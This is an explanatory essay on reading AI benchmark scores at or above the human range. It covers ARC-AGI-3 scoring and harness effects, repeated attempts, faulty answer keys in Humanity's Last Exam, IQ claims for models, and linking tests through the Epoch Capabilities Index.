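Here *h* is the baseline and *a* is the model's number of actions. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. Without the square, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would score 50%. A level the model doesn't complete scores 0.

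The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 67%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

Scores from before and after 14 April 2026 aren't comparable. On that date the foundation changed the baseline from the second-best person to the median person, raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, and replaced fifteen of the public games with new versions. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) warns that a comparison across the change mixes differences in the quality of the system with changes to the games and the scoring rules.

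### Time, tools and memory

An examiner should give people and machines equal help, but what counts as equal is often hard to decide. For example, participants in the human study had about 20 minutes per game and had to stop after 30, but a limit in minutes would mean little for a model, whose speed depends on its hardware. The games therefore wait for the player to move, and the foundation stops a model after five times the baseline number of actions. This cutoff has little effect on the model's score, because a level solved at that point would earn only (1/5)², or 4%.

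Tools are easier to equalise. The human test-takers had none, and by default ARC Prize doesn't let models run code. It also forbids web searches, partly because a search could leak the private games.

Memory proved much harder. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, but whether a model does depends on the harness, the software through which it receives the test, keeps notes and gives its answers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the foundation's harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

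OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes. The model kept its reasoning, and when the record grew too long, the software summarised it (which OpenAI calls compaction) instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

François Chollet, who co-founded the ARC Prize, accepted such changes as fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguished harnesses built for the benchmark from general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that letting each company choose its settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The article also compared OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude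 Opus 5 scored on the private ones, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it on the private games with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter keeps the model's reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, including these four:

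| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, which let the model keep its conclusions instead of working them out again before every move. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that with the adapter, Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

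The headline of Constantin's article goes too far. The adapter let Astra use an ability that the standard harness had partly blocked, but Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by itself, and the adapter contained no information about them. With similar settings in OpenAI's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, though on different games.

Some harnesses do supply the ability being tested. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 while working on three public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that it raised the model's score on another game, TR87, from 0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0% with and without it. The researchers' built-in strategies worked for some games but not others. A good check on any harness is therefore whether it helps on games its designers never saw, and Astra's adapter passed this check on all 55 private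 games.

For a comparison with people, the adapter seems the fairer choice, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. For a comparison between companies, the standard harness removes one difference, but it may suit some models better than others. The foundation now reports both. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the top scores up to 20 November 2026 without naming the harness, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores from the results that the foundation released on 4 December:

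| Model | Score in the foundation's list | Standard harness |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Faisal confirms that the OpenAI and Google models earned their higher scores with an adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 presumably did too. The harness changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the foundation's list, but with the standard harness it is 11 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

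Quoting a score without naming its harness can lead to false comparisons. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including one from The Next Web, which later published Constantin's correction. Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

Presentation may also matter, because people see a coloured picture while models receive a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that systems' performance depends on perception, not planning. The foundation disagrees and cites Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same numbers and scored 97.1% on the game TR87 once it had a good strategy. This shows that one model could play one game well from numbers, but the format could still make play harder.

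### Repeated attempts

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the result of a single attempt is partly luck. Keeping the best of several attempts is worse because it overstates the model's ability. A model that solves a puzzle half the time will solve it at least once in four attempts about 94% of the time. The examiner should fix the number of attempts in advance and report the average score and how much the scores vary.

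ARC Prize runs each configuration once instead of averaging several runs. Astra's four results with the adapter range from 98.4% to 99.9% in no particular order, which gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. A difference of about a point between two models near 100% may mean nothing. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the highest of the four results. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of how different harnesses affect the same games, averages its repeated runs and also lists each one.

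An average can also hide whether a model misses the same questions every time or different ones on each attempt. Suppose one system always answers the same 90 questions out of 100 correctly and always misses the other 10, while another has a 90% chance of answering any given question correctly on each attempt. Both average 90%. But if a question counts only when all five attempts are right, the consistent system still scores 90%, and the erratic one scores about 59% (0.9⁵).

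Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026, tests this kind of reliability by checking whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight variations (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*). Retries reveal erratic answers, and variations can also expose a memorised answer that no longer fits. Simple questions are useful even for testing a system that outperforms people, because hard work contains many simple steps. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 of them without an error only about 60% of the time.

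### Counting steps and cost

When several systems solve every problem, the number of right answers no longer separates them, but the number of steps still can. Take an invented game with five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions:

| Player | Actions per level | Levels solved | Official score | Score without limits |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Human baseline | 20 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
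| Slow system | 40 | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| Quick system | 16 | 5 | 100% | 156% |
| Very quick system | 8 | 5 | 100% | 625% |

All four players solve everything. The official score separates the slow system from the others, but gives the quick and very quick systems the same 100% as the human baseline. Only the action counts or an uncapped score would show that the very quick system needs half as many actions as the quick one.

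A system reaches the 115% limit for a single level when (*h*/*a*)² = 1.15, which requires only about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. The foundation set the limit because a system might find a loophole and finish a 20-action level in 2 actions, and that level's score would then outweigh the rest of the game. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 objects that the rules "prevent measurement of super-human performance" and make the score nearly a yes-or-no verdict on whether a system matches the best human. The first objection is right, but the second is overstated, because the baseline is a middling finisher and systems below it can score anywhere from 0% to 100%.

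Researchers can get around the limit on scores by publishing more than the score. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a visual harness, reports total actions to distinguish runs with equal scores. *Witness* (2026), a related set of puzzles, also reports uncapped scores and compares each system with the smallest number of actions that could solve the level. This comparison still has a ceiling, because no player can use fewer actions than that, however intelligent.

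The foundation's most informative result about Astra is that it used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This puts it well above the human average, and perhaps even further above the median of everyone tested, because the baseline leaves out people who never finished the level. Only 6 of the 12 people who tried TR87 completed it, for example, so the baseline for its last level is the fourth-best result of 12. But the result doesn't make Astra superhuman, because the comparison group was ordinary members of the public who were new to the games.

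The payments may also have made people look less efficient than they could be. Participants earned $5 for each game they finished in a limited session, so they had a reason to play fast but no reason to use fewer actions. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, and trying something is often quicker than thinking it through. To find out how few actions people need, the foundation would have to pay them for using fewer and give them time to plan.

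Action counts don't include thinking, so a model's score is the same however long it reasons before a move. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots each score against its cost. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. A participant who tried nine games in a session cost the foundation about $14 to $19 per game. So Astra used fewer actions than most people who finished, but cost far more. Prices change, and the foundation uses retail ones, so it helps to record the amount of computation or text as well. Constantin reports that on games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% less text and were about 3.7 times as fast.

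An examiner can also fix the budget in advance and compare scores. In the foundation's 2026 competition, each ARC-AGI-3 entry had to run for at most nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The entry used an openly available language model, compressed to fit the hardware, which recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Its designers built it for this benchmark, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's. But the score does show how much a system can achieve on a small budget, which readers could not see from a table that listed scores without budgets.

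## Reading a score at or near the top of a human test

In September 2026, two AI models scored an IQ of 151, the maximum, on an online Mensa test. A top score can mislead for three reasons, each of which needs its own fix: the items may be too easy, the norm sample may include nobody as able as the test-taker, or the answer key may be wrong.

### Questions that are too easy

Suppose one system has a 99% chance of solving each item in a test, and another has a 99.99% chance. Over 10,000 items, the weaker system would make about 100 mistakes and the stronger one about 1. On a test of 35 items, their chances of a perfect score are:

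0.99³⁵ ≈ 70%

0.9999³⁵ ≈ 99.7%

Both systems will usually get everything right, even though one is stronger. If an examiner initially thought a system was equally likely to be either one, a perfect score would raise the probability that it was the stronger one from 50% to only 59%.

Item response theory, the family of statistical models that place abilities and difficulties on one scale, shows how much such a test leaves out. The simplest of these models is named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the probability that a test-taker with ability θ (theta) solves an item of difficulty *b*:

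P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − *b*)))

The scale's unit is the logit. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, or about 2.7. A test-taker whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it. A system with a 99% chance is 4.6 logits above the item, and a system with a 99.99% chance is 9.2 logits above it. The two systems are 4.6 logits apart, so on items hard enough that the weaker one solved only half, the stronger one would solve 99%.

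The standard error measures how far an estimate of ability is likely to be off by chance. In the Rasch model it is:

SE = 1 / √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all items)

Here *p* is the test-taker's chance of solving each item. An item is most informative when *p* is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. Such an item contributes 0.25 to the sum, so 35 of them give a standard error of 1/√8.75, or about 0.34 logits. If the items are 6 logits too easy, *p* is 99.75%, each item contributes about 0.0025, and the standard error is about ten times as large.

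| How far the test-taker is above the items | Chance of solving each item | Standard error with 35 items |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 logits | 50% | 0.34 logits |
| 2 logits | 88% | 0.52 logits |
| 4 logits | 98.2% | 1.27 logits |
| 6 logits | 99.75% | 3.40 logits |

An examiner would need about 3,500 of the easiest items to learn as much as from 35 well-matched ones. A perfect score is worse still, because the model has no best estimate for it. A higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely, so the examiner can only set a lower limit. For example, a system with a 92% chance on each item gets all 35 right about 5% of the time, so a perfect score makes a much lower ability unlikely but rules out nothing higher.

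Real tests mix easy and hard items, so differences between top scores depend almost entirely on a few hard ones. According to *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, one or two questions may separate an IQ of 145 from one of 150. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the same pattern in tests for AI. As models master the easy items, which are the majority, only the hardest still separate them. Keeping the questions secret doesn't make them harder, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) challenges the common assumption that private questions keep a test informative.

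Stricter marking can separate systems near the top of a test without harder questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) grouped simple prompts into families of four closely related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt. When a model had to get every prompt in a family right, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. But the stricter score still measures reliability on easy questions, and two systems that are equally reliable on those could differ enormously on hard ones.

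### Ranks without people

Harder items would not be enough to extend the IQ scale, because an IQ is a rank among people. With a standard deviation of 15, the normal curve gives these frequencies:

| IQ | Standard deviations above the mean | People who score this high or higher |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
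| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8 billion |

The world has a little over 8 billion people, so the highest IQ that corresponds to a rank among them is about 195. Counting everyone who has ever lived, roughly 100 billion people, would raise the limit only to about 200. An IQ of 300 would belong to about 1 person in 10⁴⁰, far more people than have ever existed, so it doesn't correspond to a rank in any real group. Someone who says that a machine has an IQ of 300 may mean that it is extremely capable, but the number gives no information beyond that.

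Norm samples include too few people with very high IQs to support scores at the top of the scale. A sample of 2,000 people should include about three with an IQ of 145 or more, and probably none with 160. Warne, a psychologist who works for a company that sells an IQ test, estimates in *What is the highest possible IQ* that a test-maker would have to test several hundred thousand people to check that a test works at 160 and above. He gives this as the reason most professional tests stop at around 145. A test-maker can extend the bell curve on paper, but any score above the highest in the sample is then based on the shape of the curve rather than a count of people.

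Famous IQs above 200 usually come from an old formula based on mental age. *What is the highest IQ ever recorded?* (Dolan, 2026) traces the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant's figure of 228 to a test she took at the age of ten, which gave her a mental age of 22 years and 10 months. A modern IQ of 228 would be rarer than 1 in 100 quadrillion. As an adult, she scored 186 on another test. In 1990, Guinness dropped its record for the highest IQ because it had concluded that tests were too unreliable at that level.

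Counting the winners of competitions is one way around small norm samples. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* does this for mathematics. About 4.1 million people are born in the United States each year, and six students a year make the national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That is about 1 in 680,000, which corresponds to an IQ of 170. An American gets a perfect score at the Olympiad about once every two years, or 1 in 8 million, which corresponds to 177. When AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 42 out of 42 in July 2026, the essay gave them a "Math IQ" of at least 177.

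This method draws on millions of people instead of a few thousand, but most of them never trained for the Olympiad, and a country may send only six contestants even if it has more good candidates. The rarity of a medal therefore reflects opportunity as well as ability. The resulting rank also applies only to competition mathematics, and a full score of 42 doesn't show how far the test-taker's ability extends beyond the test.

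### Errors in the answer key

Errors in an answer key lower the highest score a test-taker can get by answering correctly. If the key to a 100-item test has 10 wrong answers, a system that answers every item correctly scores 90. Suppose another system solves 98% of the other 90 items and gives the key's wrong answer on five of the faulty ones. It scores 88.2 + 5 = 93.2 on average and ranks above the system that made no mistakes.

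Faulty items also make up a larger share of a system's apparent errors as the system improves. Suppose no system gives the wrong answer listed in a faulty key. A system that knows half the answers loses 55 marks on this test, 10 of them (18%) on faulty items. One that knows 99% of the answers loses 10.9 marks, 92% of them on faulty items. The effect also appears in image recognition, where *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that for the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of errors were on images flagged as mislabelled.

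Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions in over a hundred subjects, has had the most scrutiny. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, explains how they chose the questions. They offered $500,000 in prizes and rejected any question that leading models could already answer. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, which yielded about 13,000 questions that the models failed.

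That filter lets through questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. If only 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys, that would be 3,500, equal to more than a quarter of the 13,000 that passed. Expert reviewers then checked the questions, but they didn't have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes.

FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, examined the 321 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had no images. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people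 have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that lists of the gases found on Earth omit it.

A later version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports the organisers' own check, which put expert disagreement at about 18% on questions about biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, but if the two audits are roughly right, a system that answered every question in these subjects correctly would score only between about 70% and 82%. A much higher score would be suspicious, because the system would have to reproduce the answer key's mistakes.

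Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in the exam for *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some corrections affected only the explanation, so the share of wrong answers is smaller than these numbers might suggest. Among the questions that failed the first check, about 37% of those in mathematics had an answer that was definitely wrong, while in engineering and the humanities the reviewers mostly couldn't tell whether the answer was right.

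One of the wrong keys concerned a method of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word, and a target model accepts it with probability:

min(1, P(target) / P(draft))

P(target) and P(draft) are the probabilities that the two models give to the word. The question asked how often the target accepts the word when both models are the same. The two probabilities are then equal, so in theory the rate is exactly 1. The answer key was "less than 1" because chips round numbers slightly differently in the two steps, so a model that answered from the theory would have been marked wrong.

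Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions, using only questions without images. The last two columns cover just the questions whose wording or answer they had changed:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
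| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The models kept the same order on the full exam, so the original version was still usable for ranking them, but it was a poor guide to how much they knew. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 went from third place to first. Every model also did better on the corrected questions than on the exam as a whole, which suggests that many of those questions had passed the difficulty filter because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were hard.

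Part of the gain may have come from new keys that lean towards answers models tend to give, because the researchers used language models to propose and check corrections, though experts made the final decisions. The 689 uncertain questions also remain in the full version. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranking, with 55.5%. As the leading models get closer to the limit set by the key, their remaining errors become less informative.

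Examiners can look for bad answer keys by checking which systems miss an item. If strong systems fail an item that weak ones pass, the item is probably flawed. Psychologists have used such checks for decades, but *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that AI researchers rarely do. Uncaught errors can spread when newer tests reuse old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found newer tests that had inherited mistakes this way from older ones, including GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

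### The Mensa score of 151

The two models with full marks on the Mensa test were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the latter working from pictures of the puzzles. 网易 reports that each model solved all 35 puzzles in each of its last seven attempts on Tracking AI, a website that regularly gives models this test. The site's maximum score is 151, and one mistake lowers it to 148.

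A person who gave the same answers would get a lower score. Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* gives people 25 minutes and reports an IQ between 85 and 145, so even a perfect paper gets only 145. The six points above 145 come from Tracking AI's own conversion. Ruf notes in *More About IQ Scores* that free online tests generally have higher top scores than the ones specialists give in person. Mensa International's *Mensa IQ Challenge* uses the same Norwegian test and describes it as "for entertainment purposes only".

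Seven perfect scores are better evidence of reliability than one. Together they amount to 245 correct answers. A system with a 99% chance of answering each item correctly would achieve this only about 9% of the time, while one with a 99.99% chance would achieve it about 98% of the time. So the models are probably very reliable on these 35 puzzles. But every attempt used the same puzzles, so more perfect scores would not show whether the models could solve harder ones.

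The attempts are also not fully independent. A model that remembers an answer will remember it every time, and one that tends to choose the same option may repeat a lucky guess. Each puzzle has six options, and wrong answers carry no penalty. Very few items separate the two top models from the others. According to 网易, almost every model solves the first ten puzzles, but only five solve the 35th and only two solve the 33rd. The article also prints the answer to the 33rd, so future models may learn it from there.

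Small differences near the top mean even less. Earlier in 2026, CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported that this OpenAI model scored 150. If that score was also an average of seven attempts, and each mistake lowered an attempt's score by three points, GPT-5.4 Pro made two or three mistakes in 245 answers.

网易 also states that only about 1 person in 3,000 has an IQ of 151 or more. That is correct for the normal curve, but nobody checked it by counting perfect scores among 3,000 people who took this test. Both models solved every puzzle in a test on which most people miss many, so they are well above the human average at this kind of puzzle. The test can't show whether they are better than the best people, who could also get 35 out of 35.

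### AI IQ's hand-calibrated curves

A project called AI IQ tries to avoid the limits of a single puzzle test. VentureBeat described it in May 2026, when it covered more than 50 models. Its creator, the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, took 12 existing benchmarks and sorted them into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. For each benchmark, a "hand-calibrated" curve converts the score to an IQ. The model's final IQ is the average of the four groups:

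IQ = ¼ (abstract + mathematical + programming + academic)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with an IQ of about 136, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with about 132. The curves limit the IQ a model can get from an easy benchmark or one likely to have leaked into training data. Missing results lower a model's IQ, so a company can't improve its model's ranking by leaving out results from a weak area.

Critics objected that models' abilities are too uneven to sum up in one number. One pointed out that GPT-5.5 had reached the limit of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, but still failed half of ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Another complained that the AI IQ site doesn't explain how it made or checked its curves. VentureBeat found this complaint only partly fair, because the site lists its benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve. But it doesn't publish its raw data or exact formulas, so outsiders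 can't reproduce the scores.

Readers defended the project by saying that its charts made progress easier to follow than another large table would. VentureBeat agreed that comparing dozens of companies' own tables would be worse. AI IQ also covers much more than the Mensa test, which contains only visual patterns. It is useful as a summary of 12 benchmarks that puts models in a rough order, and that order would be the same if Shea called the result "points" instead of IQ.

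To justify reading the points as a human rank, Shea would have to give the benchmarks to many people with known IQs and fit the curves to their results. But few people have IQs above 145, and those who can solve research-level mathematics problems have usually studied the subject for years, so the fitted curve would reflect their training as well as their intelligence.

Without such data, Shea has to use judgement to set the top of each curve. If a model's mathematics score reached the end of the scale, and Shea changed the IQ for that score from 150 to 180, the model's overall IQ would rise by 7.5 points even though its answers were the same. A model could plausibly reach the end of the scale now, since OpenAI has reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, one of the 12 benchmarks.

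Two sites can therefore give the same model very different ranks. In May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an IQ of about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on Tracking AI. Among people, those scores would rank about 1 in 52 and 1 in 320. Other scores in the same range can be mistaken for IQs, such as the score of about 162 that Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro on a scale linking many benchmarks.

### Tests for very able children

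Psychologists met these ceilings long ago in children who got full marks on tests for their age. The mathematician Terence Tao is a well-documented case. Dolan describes how the Australian educator Ken Clements gave him a test of mathematical operations when he was seven, and he got 60 out of 60. A year later the psychologist Julian Stanley sent Tao's family the SAT, the American university entrance exam that 17-year-olds usually take. Tao scored 760 out of 800 on the mathematics section.

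Giving a child a test designed for older people is called above-level testing. Stanley had made it the basis of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which he started at Johns Hopkins University in the early 1970s. The study gave the SAT to 12- and 13-year-olds who had already done extremely well on tests for their own age. Their scores had bunched at the top of the school tests but spread out over much of the SAT's range. In the Rasch model, the standard error was smaller on the SAT because its items were close to the children's ability, while the school tests' items were far below it.

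The early SAT scores reflected real differences that ordinary school tests had missed. In follow-up studies over several decades, David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and their colleagues found that these scores predicted later achievement even within the top 1%. The highest scorers earned more doctorates and patents than the others.

Another method is to extend the norms. Under the usual scoring of a Wechsler test, two children can both get the maximum score on a subtest even though one solved more items, because the conversion table reaches its maximum before the last item. Extended norms give credit for the extra items. In 2008, Pearson published extended norms for the fourth edition of its children's test, which raised the highest possible IQ from 160 to 210. As a rank, 210 would mean about 1 person in 9 trillion, so it can only be a label for a very high score.

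Extended norms won't help with the Mensa result, because a model that has solved all 35 puzzles has no more correct answers to count. Above-level testing is more useful. After a full score, examiners should give the system a harder test, ideally one on which it solves about half the items, and report that result without converting it to an IQ. Tao's 760 shows how he did on an exam for teenagers, but the IQ of 220 to 230 that researchers derived from it is a guess. Tao called the test "extremely noisy at these scales" and thought it more realistic to say only that his IQ was above 175.

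Stanley valued the SAT for young children partly because most of them had not been taught the mathematics in it and had to work it out. That advantage doesn't carry over to language models, which have probably been trained on thousands of SAT questions with solutions, along with textbooks that teach the material. A harder human exam may therefore test how much a model has memorized, even if a 12-year-old could pass it only by reasoning.

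Above-level testing also requires a group more advanced than the one being tested. Twelve-year-olds can take a test for 17-year-olds because older students and their teachers have already written the questions, agreed on the answers and supplied the norms. No older age group could provide such a test for a system that outperforms all adults.

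## Extending the scale by linking tests of different difficulty

A stronger AI system can play the role that older students play in above-level testing. If two systems have taken the same two tests, their scores show how much harder one test is than the other. This method, which psychometricians call linking, lets the harder test measure systems that get everything right on the easier one.

### Two models and two tests

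Linking needs a formula that relates a score to the ability of the system and the difficulty of the test. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the system's capability and *D* is the test's difficulty, on the same scale. A system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope *a* determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. This is the Rasch model with a slope added, applied to the score on a whole test instead of a single item. Turned round, it gives the distance between a system and a test:

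*C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)) / *a*

Suppose that two models have taken two tests, both with a slope of 1:

| | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Model A | 50% | 12% |
| Model B | 98% | 88% |

Model A is level with the easier test, because ln(0.50/0.50) = 0. Its log-odds on the harder test are ln(0.12/0.88), or about −2, so that test is about 2 units above A. Model B's log-odds on the harder test are ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, which puts B about 2 units above that test and 4 above A. B's log-odds on the easier test imply nearly the same gap between the models, since ln(0.98/0.02) is about 3.9.

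A third test can extend the chain. If B scores 12% on it and a newer model scores 88%, the newer model is 4 units above B and 8 above A. The newer model would get 99.97% on the easiest test, and A would get 0.25% on the hardest. None of these tests alone could have measured the distance between A and the newer model.

Nobody knows the slopes in advance, but the same scores help to estimate them. The gap between A and B, before dividing by the slope, is 3.89 on the easier test and 3.98 on the harder one. If we set the easier test's slope to 1, the harder test's slope is 3.98/3.89, or about 1.02.

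### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI does this with dozens of benchmarks at once to produce its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had taken every benchmark. They then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced these scores. The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates or the amount of computation used to train them.

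The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, a test of common sense called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses more convenient numbers, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score is relative to those two.

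The *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The last two rows here apply the same formula to higher scores on the index:

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separates the first two models better, but by 169 its scores are close to the maximum, while WeirdML scores can still rise somewhat. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off. A test is very sensitive in a narrow range if all its questions are about equally difficult. If their difficulties vary widely, the test covers a wide range, but its results are noisy because it has few questions at each level.

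OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was a record when it came out on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about the same score as Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra should score 50% on a new benchmark with a difficulty of 169. Claude Fable 5.2 should score about 74% on it if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI and about 60% if it is as shallow as WeirdML.

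Small differences in score are less reliable than that calculation suggests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an earlier index score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI refits the whole scale whenever it adds results, so a model's score can change even if its own results stay the same. In November it also changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. According to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), the new method gives better-justified uncertainties and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

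Since September 2024, about when companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5.2 is above that trend, though Bogaart and colleagues note that this is only one data point. Ho and colleagues had already found that progress nearly doubled in speed in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 of their units a year. When they tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time. They recommend using the method as an alarm that calls for further investigation.

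The index includes no human scores, so even a record score doesn't show that a model is superhuman. The best models on the index may also fall short at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### Breaks in the chain

To link tests, some models must take more than one of them. If only A had taken the easier test and only B the harder one, we would know that A was level with the easier test and B was 2 units above the harder one, but not how far apart A and B were. For this reason, Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

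The tests must also overlap in difficulty. Suppose model A scores 50% on the easier test and 0% on the harder one, while model B scores 100% and 50%. Both models have taken both tests, but the results are consistent with a gap of either 10 or 50 units between them. Only scores well between 0% and 100% can determine the gap, and Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

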